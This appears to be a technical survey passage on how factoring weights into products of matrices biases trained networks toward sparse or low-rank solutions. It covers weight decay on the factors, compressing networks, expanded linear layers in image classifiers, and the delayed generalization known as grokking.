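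As the starting values shrink toward zero, training with two or more factors approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values of the weights. Adding factors speeds up the approach to this limit but does not change it. The relative sizes of the starting values do not affect the limit either, but when the starting values are large, their relative sizes determine how heavily each squared weight counts.

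The benefit can be large if the true weights are sparse. When only r of d random input features matter, the solution with the smallest L1 norm generalizes well from on the order of r·log d examples, while the solution with the smallest L2 norm needs on the order of d. However, a very small initialization slows training, and the network may not recover the sparse weights until late.

### Finite steps and minibatches

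These results describe gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extended them to ordinary gradient descent with any number of factors. For w = u², one step multiplies each weight by (1 − 2ηgᵢ)². With a step size η of 0.005 and a gradient gᵢ of −1, one step multiplies the weight by 1.0201, while gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by 1.0202.

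Bartolomaeus and Rauhut treat these discrepancies as small errors in mirror descent and add them up over the run. They prove that, for small enough steps, gradient descent converges to the solution that gradient flow would reach from slightly different starting weights. Their bound on the accumulated error is proportional to the largest step size. Earlier analyses that discretized gradient flow for deep diagonal networks required exponentially small steps.

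They prove the same for minibatch training, with probability one, when all weights are nonnegative. The result requires that an exact solution exist, so the minibatch noise dies out as the loss approaches zero. The finite steps change how heavily each weight counts in the sum of absolute values, but do not directly make the solution sparser. The weights that moved most, which are the ones that end up nonzero, count more.

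In a test with 20 equations, 100 unknowns and 3 nonzero true weights, gradient descent initialized at 0.00001 recovered the three weights and left the others near zero. It also converged with larger steps than the theorem allows, so the theorem's limit on step size is stricter than necessary.

### Weight decay as a penalty on absolute values

Weight decay on the factors gives sparsity without a tiny initialization, because the smallest value of ½(u² + v²) over all factorizations w = uv is |w|. This is the elementwise version of the nuclear-norm identity. In the example with input (2, 1), minimizing half the squared error with a weight decay of 0.01 gives w = (0.9975, 0) when each weight is a product of two factors, and the second weight is exactly zero. Training w directly with the same decay gives (0.798, 0.399).

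With D factors, the penalty on a weight w is (D/2)·|w|^(2/D), the same form as for singular values, so adding factors increases the penalty on small weights relative to large ones. The penalty on a weight of 0.01 is 1% of the penalty on a weight of 1 with two factors, 4.6% with three and 10% with four. Adding factors therefore changes the preferred solution, unlike when the initialization shrinks toward zero.

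This identity is useful in practice because the factored loss is smooth. A penalty on absolute values has a kink at zero, where a sparse solution needs its weights to be, and ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across it. *spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2022) proves that for two factors, the local minima of the factored loss correspond exactly to those of the penalized loss, even in a nonlinear network, so factoring adds no bad local minima. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) extends the correspondence to any number of factors. With three or more, however, weights can get stuck at zero, as modes do in deeper matrix products.

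### Compressing networks with factored weights

Both groups replaced every weight of ordinary image classifiers with a product of factors, trained with weight decay, and then multiplied the factors back together. They report the compression ratio, the total number of weights divided by the number that remain nonzero. Ziyin and Wang used two factors per weight in ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and trained it on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 93% with ordinary weight decay and stayed above 90% at a compression ratio of 500, where 99.8% of the weights are zero. They state that this was five times sparser than any competing method at that accuracy.

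Their comparison probably overstates the advantage. In their runs, magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, fell to chance accuracy at a compression ratio of 10. Kolb and colleagues also tested it on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and it stayed within 5 percentage points of the uncompressed network up to a ratio of 211. The table gives the highest compression that Kolb and colleagues reached within that margin. SynFlow prunes before training.

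| Method | LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 141 | 466 | 484 | 60 |
| Three factors | 506 | 573 | 440 | 67 |
| Four factors | 486 | 445 | 215 | 13 |
| Magnitude pruning | 156 | 211 | 37 | 60 |
| SynFlow | 141 | 210 | 46 | 24 |

Factoring helped greatly on three of the four problems but hardly at all on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest. Three factors were usually better than two, while a fourth made results worse on the larger networks. With a margin of 10 points, four factors did better, and three factors reached a ratio of 1,456 on CIFAR-10.

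The smooth formulation itself also matters, even though its penalty is the same in theory as the ordinary absolute-value penalty. To reach 80% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a network trained with the ordinary penalty and then pruned needed twice as many weights as one with two factors. Ziyin and Wang saw a similar gap on medical gene-expression datasets, each with about 300 patients and 40,000 features. A network with the ordinary penalty did poorly, while their factored models beat an established feature-selection method on five of six datasets.

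Deeper products are harder to train than the matching minima suggest. If four factors each start with a typical size of 0.1, their product starts near 0.0001, so standard initialization makes the network's signals vanish. Enlarging the factors restores the variance, but products of Gaussian numbers still cluster near zero, with a few very large exceptions, so many weights never move. Kolb and colleagues therefore also cut off the smallest and largest starting values. The learning rate mattered too. A four-factor network trained with a small learning rate generalized as well as a network with 99.4% of its weights at zero, but did not become sparse.

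### Why a fully connected network does not become sparse

Multiplying weights together does not always produce sparsity. When a fully connected linear network with two inputs, one output and very small initial weights is trained on the earlier equation 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, it ends near (0.8, 0.4), as direct training does. Its product matrix is a single row, and every update to that row is a combination of the gradient and the row itself. The gradient always points along (2, 1), so the row soon does too, and the two weights then stay in a 2:1 ratio. Minimizing the nuclear norm gives the same answer, because the nuclear norm of a single row is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares.

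Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network* (2023), compare the architectures directly. For a fully connected network with L layers, one output and balanced factors, they prove that gradient flow, if it fits the data, ends at the exact solution that minimizes

L/(L + 1) · ‖w‖^((L+1)/L) − w·w(0) / ‖w(0)‖^((L−1)/L)

where w(0) is the starting product and w·w(0) a dot product. As the start shrinks, the last term vanishes and only the length of w matters. It vanishes slowly in deep networks, because its size is proportional to ‖w(0)‖^(1/L). For a starting length of 0.001, this factor is 0.03 with two layers but 0.5 with ten, so a ten-layer network still leans noticeably toward the direction in which it started.

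They also study a network in which each matrix is a column times a row. With L layers, it minimizes the same expression as a fully connected network with 2L − 1 layers, so it also tends to the least-squares-norm solution when its initial weights are tiny. This is because gradient descent preserves the structure. If a fully connected network starts with only one active unit in alternate hidden layers, those layers continue to have only one active unit. Gradient descent does not preserve diagonal matrices in a fully connected network, since the first steps fill in the off-diagonal entries. The bias toward sparse weights therefore depends on the off-diagonal connections being absent, and starting them at zero is not enough.

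Convolutional layers produce a different preference, for predictors that use few frequencies. A convolution slides one set of weights along the input, which multiplies each frequency of the input by its own number, so a stack of full-width convolutions is a diagonal network acting on frequencies. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) analysed such stacks, followed by one fully connected output layer, on linearly separable classes in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. Under assumptions about convergence, an L-layer network approaches a stationary point of a sparsity penalty on the predictor's frequency coefficients, the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power 2/L. Fully connected networks instead approach the maximum-margin classifier at every depth, in line with Ji and Telgarsky's result.

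Two predictors of equal length illustrate the difference. One reads a single input, and the other averages four inputs, so its weights form a pattern with a single frequency.

| Two-layer network | Quantity it favours keeping small | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Length | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 2 |
| Convolutional | Sum of absolute frequency coefficients | 2 | 1 |

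The pattern of connections thus determines which solutions count as simple. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) treats all three architectures as cases of one model. It shows that, for a class of these networks, regression favors solutions that are small by a measure between a weighted sum of absolute values and a weighted sum of squares, in coordinates set by the architecture. The frequency result assumes filters as wide as the input. Practical filters are much narrower, and Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues caution that this can change the bias.

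## Extra linear layers inside nonlinear networks

Each dense or convolutional layer of an ordinary network applies a linear map before its nonlinearity. An engineer can train that map as a redundant product of linear factors, then multiply the factors into one layer after training, so the finished network has its original size and speed. Researchers can therefore use these expanded networks to test on real images whether factorization changes what a nonlinear network learns.

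### Expanding a layer and collapsing it again

For a dense layer with weights and biases, two factors collapse as follows:

W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2)

The collapsed layer has the weight matrix W2W1 and the bias W2b1 + b2. Longer products collapse by repeating this step.

A convolutional layer slides a k×k window over an image in which each position holds m numbers, called channels. Its weights form k² matrices K(p), one for each offset p within the window. The layer multiplies the m channels at each offset by the matrix for that offset and adds the results to get n output channels. A 1×1 convolution has only one matrix, which it applies at every position separately.

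Huh and colleagues expand a convolution by placing 1×1 convolutions after it. Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann (2020), in *ExpandNets*, put one before it and one after it. With A1 and A3 for the matrices of the 1×1 layers and K2(p) for those of the middle layer, the collapsed kernel is

K(p) = A3 · K2(p) · A1 for every offset p

Guo and colleagues also replace large kernels with stacks of 3×3 kernels. In one dimension, applying the kernel (1, 2, 1) twice is the same as applying (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) once. Similarly, three 3×3 layers cover a 7×7 window, and they can produce any 7×7 kernel if the inner layers have four times as many channels as the original layer.

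Padding and batch normalization can prevent the factors from collapsing into an equivalent single layer. Networks usually pad the image border with zeros, and all of this padding has to be applied at the first factor. Otherwise the later factors would receive zeros where a single layer uses actual values. Batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the current minibatch, is linear only after training, so placing it between the factors would change more than the parameterization.

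### Accuracy on image classification

In the main controlled test, Huh and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional and two dense layers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They replaced each layer with two, four or eight linear layers and tuned the learning rate separately for each version. Without expansion, the network reached 57.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of the expanded versions.

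| Layers expanded | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense only | 58.4 | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| Convolutional only | 61.0 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Both | 61.2 | 63.5 | 61.5 |

The 6.5-point gain from fourfold expansion is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was below 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 86.9% to at most 89.1%, and expanding only the dense layers eightfold lowered it by a point. All these figures are based on the best test accuracy reached during training, which somewhat overstates the performance of every version.

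On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, Huh and colleagues replaced each layer with two. The gain shrank as the original network became deeper:

| Network | Layers | Original | Expanded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 1.8 |
| ResNet10 | 10 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 0.9 |
| ResNet18 | 18 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |

Expansion no longer helped from ResNet34 on, and Huh and colleagues describe the expanded models as worse than the originals. They conclude that deep networks already have a strong bias toward low rank, and that more linear layers make this bias too strong. They also found that retuning weight decay was important for the larger models. Weight decay on the factors itself penalizes rank, so the ImageNet gains may come partly from a change in that penalty.

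To see whether an ordinary penalty could do the same job, they added several to the unexpanded CIFAR network:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| Squared weights | 87.2 | 57.0 |
| Effective rank | 86.9 | 57.2 |
| Nuclear norm | 87.0 | 58.1 |
| Absolute weights | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Twofold expansion | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| Twofold expansion and absolute weights | 89.7 | 63.3 |

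Expansion outperformed every penalty, and the penalties aimed directly at rank helped little. The expanded network learned lower-rank features, but low rank is unlikely to be the only reason for its accuracy, since a nuclear-norm penalty added only 1.1 points on CIFAR-100. Easier optimization may also contribute. Guo and colleagues found that networks with expanded convolutions converged faster than compact ones and had gradients that were more consistent across minibatches.

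In both the original and the expanded network, the effective rank of the weights fell early in training and then slowly rose again, which the theory of small, balanced factors doesn't predict. Huh and colleagues suspect that the theory's assumptions about balanced starting weights and infinitesimal steps fail in networks of this size.

### Targets of high rank

A preference for low rank should hurt when the true function has high rank, and Huh and colleagues confirmed this with linear networks. They trained networks of various depths on regression problems whose true matrix had rank 4, 16 or 30. Deeper networks had lower test error at rank 4 and higher test error at rank 30. At ranks 4 and 16, every depth fitted the training data exactly, so the differences in test error came from which exact solution each network learned.

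Deep networks also failed to fit the training data when the target had high rank. On a target of rank 24, a very deep linear network still had a training loss of 0.08 after 10,000 passes through the data, even with the best learning rate in the sweep. Huh and colleagues attribute this to the low-rank bias, but say a better optimizer might succeed. Slow learning of weak modes is a more likely cause, since redundant linear products have no bad local minima for squared error. By the one-mode equation, with 16 factors and the same gradient, a mode of strength 0.1 grows 75 times more slowly than a mode of strength 1.

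This slowness can help when the training data are noisy. With fixed noise added to the training outputs, shallow linear networks fitted it perfectly, while deeper ones could not and predicted noiseless test data better.

### Parameter volume or gradient dynamics

Researchers disagree about why expanded networks tend to learn low-rank solutions. One explanation is the gradient dynamics described in earlier sections, in which strong modes grow faster than weak ones. Another, proposed by Huh and colleagues, is that deeper networks produce low-rank features for a larger share of their possible weight settings. If so, almost any method of fitting the weights to the data would be more likely to find a low-rank solution.

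A product of diagonal matrices shows how depth could have this effect. Suppose each layer multiplies each of two modes by 2 or ½ at random. After one layer, their strengths differ by at most a factor of 4. After 16 layers, they differ by a factor of 16 or more about 60% of the time. Random differences between modes compound with depth, so a few modes come to dominate.

Huh and colleagues confirmed the pattern by drawing 4,096 random networks at each depth, both linear and with ReLUs. For each network, they computed the matrix of similarities between its feature vectors for 256 inputs, and the effective rank of this matrix fell with depth. They also proved that in very large linear networks with Gaussian weights, adding a layer never increases the effective rank of the product of the weight matrices.

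These results concern untrained networks. To show that the preference does not depend on gradient descent, Huh and colleagues trained linear networks with five other methods, and deeper networks ended at lower effective rank with all of them. Three of the five (Nesterov momentum, Adam and L-BFGS) still use gradients of the factors, so they do little to distinguish the two accounts. Random search uses no gradients, but it kept only the best of 100,000 random networks, and that network did not fit the data. Its low rank is therefore evidence about random networks in general and does not show which solutions are common among networks that fit the data exactly.

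The strongest case is CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that uses no gradients and fit the data exactly. Its result is still compatible with a dynamic explanation, because a small random change to one factor changes the product by an amount that depends on the other factors. Strong modes can therefore move further than weak ones without any gradient.

In both accounts, the starting point alone can't explain the preference. When Huh and colleagues started networks of every depth from the low-rank distribution of a 32-layer product, the shallower networks still ended at higher rank. In a similar control on MobileNet, a compact image classifier, Guo and colleagues collapsed an expanded network before training it. It reached 66.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as with standard initialization (66.5%), while the network trained in expanded form reached 69.4%.

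The accounts make different predictions about width. The equation for balanced gradient flow doesn't contain the inner widths, so widening the inner layers shouldn't change the bias. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) draw random weights until a setting fits the data, instead of training the network. For matrix factorization, with or without a nonlinearity, they prove that solutions found this way generalize better as depth increases but worse as width increases. They also prove that gradient descent generalizes better than random drawing when the layers are wide.

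This is likely because the entries of a very wide random product are nearly Gaussian, like those of a single random matrix, so the preference for low rank disappears. Redundant products are wide by definition, so this is a serious problem for the volume account.

The two explanations also differ on whether the size of the starting weights matters. Doubling every weight leaves the effective rank of a linear product unchanged, so the volume account does not predict an effect of scale. But in the matrix completion experiments of Arora and colleagues, the starting scale clearly changed the rank of two-factor solutions. Gradient dynamics therefore explain more of what happens in trained products. Parameter volume may still strengthen the bias in deep, narrow products, and Huh and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary.

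### Functions that vary along few input directions

For one kind of nonlinear network, mathematicians have worked out which functions the added layers favour. The network has a single ReLU layer, and its output is a weighted sum of ReLU units:

f(x) = a · ReLU(Wx + b) + c

Expansion replaces a weight matrix W with a product of matrices. Ongie and Willett (2022) showed in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* that if such a network fits its data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, its output does not change when the input moves perpendicular to some low-dimensional subspace.

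A single-index function depends on only one weighted sum of its inputs. For example, |x₁ + x₂| is a single-index function even when there are 20 inputs, because its output changes only when x₁ + x₂ changes. A multi-index function depends on a few such sums. For instance, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) depends on two. In *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025) define a function's index rank as the number of directions along which it varies.

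The cost they study is the function's representation cost, its smallest sum of squared weights, without the biases and divided by the number of layers L. The L layers are the output weights a and the L − 1 factors of W. The penalty on W follows from the formula for products of several factors under weight decay, so the cost is the minimum, over all choices of a, W and b that give the function, of

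(1/L) · ‖a‖² + ((L − 1)/L) · (σ₁^(2/(L−1)) + σ₂^(2/(L−1)) + …)

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of W. As L grows, the cost approaches the index rank of the function. Added layers therefore favour a W of low rank, and a network whose W has rank r can respond to only r weighted sums of the inputs.

Parkinson and colleagues give an example with three training points in the plane. The target is 0 at the origin and 1 at two points at distance 1 from it, which lie at an angle φ above the horizontal axis, one on the right and one on the left. Two functions fit these points:

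- |x₁|/cos φ varies only horizontally, so it has index rank 1.
- ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x), where u and v are the two outer points, has index rank 2.

For φ = 20°, the cheapest way to write each function with two ReLU units has the following cost.

| Linear layers before the ReLU | Index rank 1 | Index rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.87 |

Without an added layer, the function of index rank 2 needs a smaller sum of squared weights than the other function, and Parkinson and colleagues prove that every other exact fit needs a larger sum. With one added linear layer, the other function needs the smaller sum. The choice affects predictions, since at the new input (0, 1) the first function gives 0 and the second gives 0.68.

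Too many linear layers can also favour a function that is too simple. Parkinson and colleagues took 32 samples of ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), which has index rank 2 and a weight penalty of 2 at every depth. They found a function of index rank 1 that fits the same samples, but it oscillates so sharply that its penalty is about 288 without added linear layers. By their formula, its penalty falls below the true function's with 16 or more linear layers.

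The experiments used target functions of 20 inputs with index rank 1, 2 or 5. Validation data determined the number of layers and the strength of weight decay. Networks with added linear layers needed fewer examples to get close to the lowest possible error. They also did better on inputs from a range twice as wide as in training. With a little label noise, the learned index rank almost always matched the true rank, and with up to eight linear layers it was never lower.

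All these targets had low index rank, so the experiments don't show how often the bias would help on other data. The theorems describe the solutions with the smallest weight norm, but don't prove that gradient descent finds them. They also don't extend easily to networks with several ReLU layers, such as the image classifiers above. When Parkinson and colleagues added ReLU layers instead of linear ones, the networks didn't learn functions of low index rank or generalize better.

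### Compact networks and stronger baselines

Guo and colleagues developed expansion to train networks small enough for phones and other limited hardware. On ImageNet, expansion with inner layers four times as wide raised the accuracy of three compact networks: MobileNet from 66.5% to 69.4%, MobileNetV2 from 63.8% to 65.6% and ShuffleNetV2 from 56.9% to 57.4%. Expansion also improved a small object detector and an image segmentation network. On CIFAR-10, it made each pass through the data take 1.7 times as long for MobileNet and twice as long for MobileNetV2, but the ordinary networks remained less accurate even when given the same training time.

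Redundancy does not explain all of their results. On a very small network with 7×7 kernels, adding 1×1 convolutions or expanding the dense layer made almost no difference. Stacks of 3×3 kernels raised its accuracy from 78.6% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.6% to 48.6% on CIFAR-100. But a stack without extra channels also gained 0.6 points on both datasets, even though it had fewer weights than the original and so could not represent every 7×7 kernel. Part of the benefit may therefore come from building large kernels out of small ones.

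The same pattern appeared when 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with random ones. With 9×9 kernels, the ordinary network had a final test error of 48.0%. Stacks of 3×3 kernels reduced it to 33.8%, while adding 1×1 convolutions reduced it only to 46.8%. The stacked version had a higher training error, so it did better by fitting fewer of the wrong labels.

Later work adapted the method. *DO-Conv* (2020) adds linear weights over the positions within a kernel instead of over its channels, and merges them into the kernel after training. *Boosting Pruned Networks with Linear Over-parameterization* (2022) expands the layers of a pruned network, fine-tunes it, and then contracts the layers again.

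The gains would probably be smaller with modern training recipes. A NeurIPS reviewer of *ExpandNets* (2020) pointed out that the original MobileNetV2 paper reports 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.8% for the baseline of Guo and colleagues. Their expanded version is still more than six points below an ordinary MobileNetV2 with better training. *DO-Conv* notes that *ExpandNets* shows an advantage only for compact networks, and Guo and colleagues say that their own AlexNet results suggest a smaller benefit for large ones. Huh and colleagues also found that the gains shrank for deeper ResNets. These results suggest that expansion helps most when a network is small or its training recipe is weak.

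The evidence is less direct for transformers. *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2025) reports that shallower transformers with three layers in each feed-forward block reached lower loss in less training time than standard ones with two. This comparison changes both the number of blocks and their contents, so it can't isolate the effect of factorization. A clean test would add only linear layers that collapse exactly into existing ones, and retune weight decay and the learning rate for both versions.

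## How factorization changes when a network generalizes

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs. Experimenters train the network on a random subset, often a quarter of the pairs, and test it on the rest. A network that groks soon gets every training pair right, but does badly on the test pairs for a long time before its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%.

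Factoring a weight matrix could affect generalization in two ways. It can make training favour a solution that generalizes when training a single matrix would lead to one that doesn't. It can also lengthen or shorten the delay before the network generalizes. Many experiments change both at once, so it helps to separate them in a small case first.

### The missing entry with a large start

In the earlier 2×2 matrix, whose three known entries are 1, training from large starting weights might fit those entries but leave the missing entry at w = 5, with a weight decay of 0.01 still applied. In a single matrix, only decay acts on w, so w = 5e^(−0.01t). In two balanced factors, decay shrinks the whole product while the data hold the known entries close to 1, and the balanced flow then gives w² ≈ 1 + 24e^(−0.04t).

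| Time since fitting | w, single matrix | w, two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If the true matrix has rank 1, so w should be 1, only the factored model groks. The single matrix passes through the right value at around t = 161 and continues toward 0. Its squared error on the missing entry still ends at 1 instead of 16, which could look like late generalization on a plot. If the true value is 0, the single matrix groks and the factored model stops at the wrong value.

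The factorization therefore determines which solution weight decay leads to. The delay comes from the large initialization, because factors that start near zero reach w ≈ 1 while still fitting the known entries. Halving the weight decay doubles all the times in the table for both models.

### How long a penalty takes to act

The last point holds far more generally. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, study gradient descent with step size η on a training loss plus λ times a penalty, which can be almost any measure of complexity. While the loss gradient is large, the weights descend to a nearby solution that fits the data. Once the loss gradient has nearly vanished, each step moves the weights by about ηλ times the gradient of the penalty. Let D be the distance from the first solution to the one that minimizes the penalized loss.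 Bringing the penalty within about τ/2 of its lowest value then takes roughly

D² / (ηλτ)

further steps. The delay scales as 1/(ηλ), so halving either the step size or the penalty strength doubles it.

The theorem requires a small λ and a starting point around which the loss gradient stays large relative to the loss. It also assumes that some minimizer of the penalized loss fits the data exactly, which is usually only approximately true. A low penalty also has to imply good predictions, and whether it does depends on the task.

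Their matrix experiment meets that last condition. The target is a 10×10 matrix of rank 2, which has 36 degrees of freedom, and the training data are 70 measurements of it. Notsawo and colleagues train a single matrix with step size η = 0.1 and a nuclear-norm penalty of strength λ = 0.0001. The training error falls to about 0.0001 early on, while the matrix is still far from the target. After that, each unneeded singular value shrinks by about 0.00001 per step, so one that starts at 0.5 takes about 50,000 steps to disappear. These values disappear in order from smallest to largest, and the error on the whole matrix then drops to the level of the training error. Across runs, the time to recover the matrix was proportional to 1/(ηλ), as predicted, and a smaller ηλ gave a more accurate final matrix.

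This experiment penalizes the nuclear norm of a single unfactored matrix, and the delay still appears. Weight decay imposes the same penalty on the product of two balanced factors.

Factoring changes how long an unneeded mode takes to disappear. If the mode's size doesn't affect the training loss, a direct nuclear-norm penalty shrinks it at the constant rate λ, while weight decay on two factors shrinks it by the same fraction per unit of time. Shrinking a mode from 0.5 to 0.001 takes about 0.5/λ units of time with the direct penalty and 3.1/λ with factors. For a mode that starts at 5, the times are 5/λ and 4.3/λ. Both methods take longer when λ is smaller, but factors remove large modes faster and small ones more slowly than the direct penalty does.

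The same scaling appeared in nonlinear networks. Notsawo and colleagues trained a ReLU network with an embedding on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs, and penalized either the squared weights, the absolute weights or the nuclear norm. With all three penalties, a smaller ηλ meant a longer delay. Under the penalty on absolute weights, the sum of squared weights grew after the network fitted the training data, even as test accuracy improved. A shrinking weight norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a network is about to generalize, although earlier work often used it as one.

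### Grokking in ordinary linear regression

Like a penalty on a single matrix, ordinary weight decay on a single weight vector can produce the delay. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove this in *To Grok Grokking* for linear regression with more weights than training examples.

Their argument splits the weight vector into two parts. The part that lies along the training inputs receives gradients and quickly fits the data. The part perpendicular to all the training inputs has no effect on the training loss, so only weight decay changes it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. Test inputs have components in those perpendicular directions, so the random starting weights there spoil the predictions until decay has removed them. As in the previous theorem, the wait is proportional to 1/(ηλ). It also grows with the logarithm of the starting variance.

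One of their experiments has 1,000 weights with starting variance 1, 100 training examples, a step size of 1 and a decay of 0.0001. For typical random inputs, their bounds imply that the model fits the training examples (squared error below 0.01) before about step 1,500 and generalizes after about step 12,000. With ten times less decay, it generalizes after about step 120,000. The measured times followed the same trends as the bounds. Both times also depended on the settings in qualitatively the same way in a two-layer ReLU network that had to learn to output zero.

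This proves that grokking can happen without any factors, but the standard for generalization is weak. Under the stated setup, a model that always outputs zero would have a mean squared error of 0.001 on new inputs, a tenth of the threshold. Late in training, the regression loses the influence of its random initialization, and it doesn't need to learn any structure in the data. Modular addition requires much more, since a network that only loses the influence of its initialization gets under 1% of the answers right.

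Linear regression can even grok without weight decay. According to Xu, Vardi and Safran, Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai found this earlier, though without a rigorous proof, for Gaussian inputs with about as many dimensions as training examples. When those two numbers are close, the training inputs barely vary along some directions. Errors in those directions affect predictions on new inputs but hardly affect the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly.

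Levi and colleagues called this grokking "without understanding". They pointed out that a sharp rise in accuracy can be an artefact of measurement. If an answer counts as correct once its error is below a cutoff, a smooth decline in error looks like a sudden jump in accuracy.

### What extra factors add

Ordinary weight decay on a single matrix or vector can't do what the nuclear-norm penalty did for the rank-2 target. Notsawo and colleagues prove that it leads to the ridge-regression solution, which misses the part of the true weights perpendicular to the measurements. Their sparse problem has 100 weights, 5 of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. With random measurements, the missing part averages about 70% of the true vector's squared length.

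When the starting weights are large, the error relative to the true weights still drops abruptly late in training. The drop looks just like grokking on a linear axis, but a logarithmic axis shows that the error levels off far above zero. The same drop occurs when there are too few measurements for any method to recover the target. It happens only because the oversized starting weights shrink, as with the single matrix in the 2×2 example. Xu, Vardi and Safran avoid this problem because their theorem requires enough training examples for small weights alone to guarantee good predictions.

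Writing each weight as a product of factors supplies the missing bias. In the depth experiments of Notsawo and colleagues, products of two, three and four factors recovered the sparse vector without a penalty, given small starting values and enough measurements, while a single factor did not. The delay seen with a single factor and a penalty on absolute weights became extremely small with two factors and vanished with three or more. The error then fell in abrupt drops separated by long plateaus. More factors recovered the vector from fewer measurements, but training took longer overall.

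A longer training run doesn't necessarily mean a longer grokking delay. A network with small factors learns slowly, but it fits the training data and recovers the true weights at the same time.

The delay returned when the products started large and were trained with a small amount of weight decay. Training first fitted the data with many unwanted nonzero weights, which weight decay then removed. Adding factors in this setting shortened the delay between fitting and generalizing and lowered the final error. The paper's abstract states that depth makes it possible "to grok or ungrok without explicitly using regularization". The experiments support this for ungrokking, but the grokking they report for factored weights comes with weight decay.

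The single factor started at a scale of 0.000001 and the products at 0.01, because products that start much smaller hardly move. The runs therefore don't measure how depth alone changes training time. The difference in scale can't explain why the single factor failed, though, because without a penalty its solution would miss the target from any small start.

For matrices, Notsawo and colleagues rely on a 2023 paper by Lyu, Jin and colleagues. In that paper, factored matrix completion with very large initial weights and slight weight decay first fits the known entries and much later finds the missing ones.

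### Fast fitting and slow simplification

The experiments so far vary the step size and the penalty. In *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) instead study how the remaining time depends on the desired precision. They train deep linear classifiers with weight decay on every layer and define two "clocks". One measures the time until the training loss falls below a chosen level, and the other the time until the product matrix is within a chosen distance of its final, simpler form.

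The first is short if the network keeps increasing its margins, the gaps between the correct class's score and the others. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, depends on these margins. If every margin eventually grows at a rate of at least ν, the loss is at most a constant times e^(−νt). Reaching a loss of ε then takes time proportional to ln(1/ε), and each hundredfold reduction in loss adds at most 4.6/ν to that time.

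The second clock concerns the sum of the loss and the penalty that decay puts on the product. Let Δ be the amount by which this sum exceeds its final value. Near the end of training, Tan and colleagues assume that the length of its gradient is proportional to Δ^θ, with θ between ½ and 1. Under gradient flow, Δ then shrinks at a rate proportional to Δ^(2θ), which gives

Δ ≈ constant · t^(−1/(2θ−1))

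With θ = ¾, for example, Δ falls as 1/t², so each hundredfold reduction in Δ multiplies the total time by ten. Fitting time grows logarithmically with the required precision while simplification time grows polynomially, so the gap between them widens as the required precision increases.

Much of this result is in the assumptions:

- The score gaps keep growing at a steady rate. Tan and colleagues prove that a fixed positive gap would not be enough for the fast rate.
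- The exponent θ is greater than ½. At exactly ½, simplification would be exponentially fast as well.
- The product matrix itself follows the gradient of its penalized loss, and from some point on its singular values change their pattern (by merging or reaching zero) only finitely often.
- A simpler product predicts better. The paper supports this with an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss, which helps only if the loss also varies little among similar inputs.

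The exponent is somewhat doubtful. In the one-mode equation for two factors with squared error, a mode shrinks exponentially if its target is below the decay threshold, and polynomially only if its target exactly equals the threshold. The third assumption also matters, because gradient descent in a real network updates the factors. With three or more factors, the gradient of the penalty on the product grows without bound as a mode approaches zero, whereas decay on the factors shrinks weak and strong modes by the same fraction. The theory explains how fitting and simplification can happen at different times, but it does not derive the length of the delay from how networks are trained.

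The two rates carry over to ReLU networks if the network enters a period in which the set of units active on each training example stops changing, the output layer keeps widening the score gaps, and the active part of the network satisfies the assumption about θ. Nobody has shown that training must reach such a period. Even then, each training example can have its own linear map, because different examples activate different units.

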